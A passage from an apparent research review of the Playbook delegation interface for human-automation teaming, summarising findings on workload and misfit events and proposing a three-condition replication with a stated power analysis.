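| Operators with high-level plays responded fastest to a misfit event (2010) | Related experiments by the same group |
| Setting the level of automation raised workload (Kidwell and others, 2012) | Tatasciore and colleagues found higher workload in 2025 when people chose how much information to see |

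The last finding has the most independent support, since a different laboratory obtained a similar result with a different task. However, it concerns how much the software should explain, which is a separate decision from how much to delegate to it.

The comparison of plays alone, waypoints alone and both together would be the most useful to repeat. It requires only a simulator and three conditions, and with 45 people, each paired comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.43. A team with no stake in Playbook could write the plays, include some events that the plays don't fit, and publish its planned comparisons before testing begins.
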